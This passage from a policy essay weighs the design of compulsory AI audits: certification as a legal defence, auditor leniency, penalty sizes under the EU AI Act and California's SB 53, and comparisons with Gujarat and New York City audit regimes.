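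An audit could then leave the public worse off than no audit. Under the original SB 813, a developer sued over harm from a certified model could have used its certificate as a defence, although the auditor might have tested an earlier version or never considered that kind of harm. The certifying bodies would also have competed for developers' business, which would have rewarded leniency, as in Gujarat before the reform.

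There is a reasonable case for some legal protection, however, because every serious evaluation creates a record that a future plaintiff can use. OpenAI's disclosures have already appeared in a complaint. A company that expects this may test less, or have its lawyers commission the tests so that it can try to keep the results confidential. Protecting developers who look hard for faults and report them would reduce the incentive to do either. The protection could cover only the version and the risks that the auditor examined, and lapse if the developer had hidden anything relevant. A blanket defence is much harder to justify, because it would also protect the company from liability for harms that nobody had checked for.

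Supporters of compulsory audits answer the paperwork objection by arguing that whether audits work depends on their scope, standards and penalties. The evidence mostly supports this view. In Gujarat, the new rules for auditors led to more honest reports and less pollution. New York City left the scope to employers and kept the fines small, and hardly any audits appeared. But the two cases differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most.

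The rules for frontier AI are uneven on those features. The EU's computing threshold gives developers less room than New York City's definition to decide that the law does not apply to them. The EU's penalties are also more serious, at up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act's timetable allowed the Commission to start imposing them in August 2026. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is a weaker deterrent. The developers with the heaviest duties under that law have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

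Standards are the weakest part of all these regimes. Local Law 144 at least prescribes a formula, but it sets no pass mark. The Code of Practice and SB 53 both let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and there is no agreed way to measure risks such as loss of control. A regulator can punish a company that skipped a test or ignored its own limit, but it will have much more trouble acting against one that set a generous limit, ran a weak test and truthfully reported a pass.
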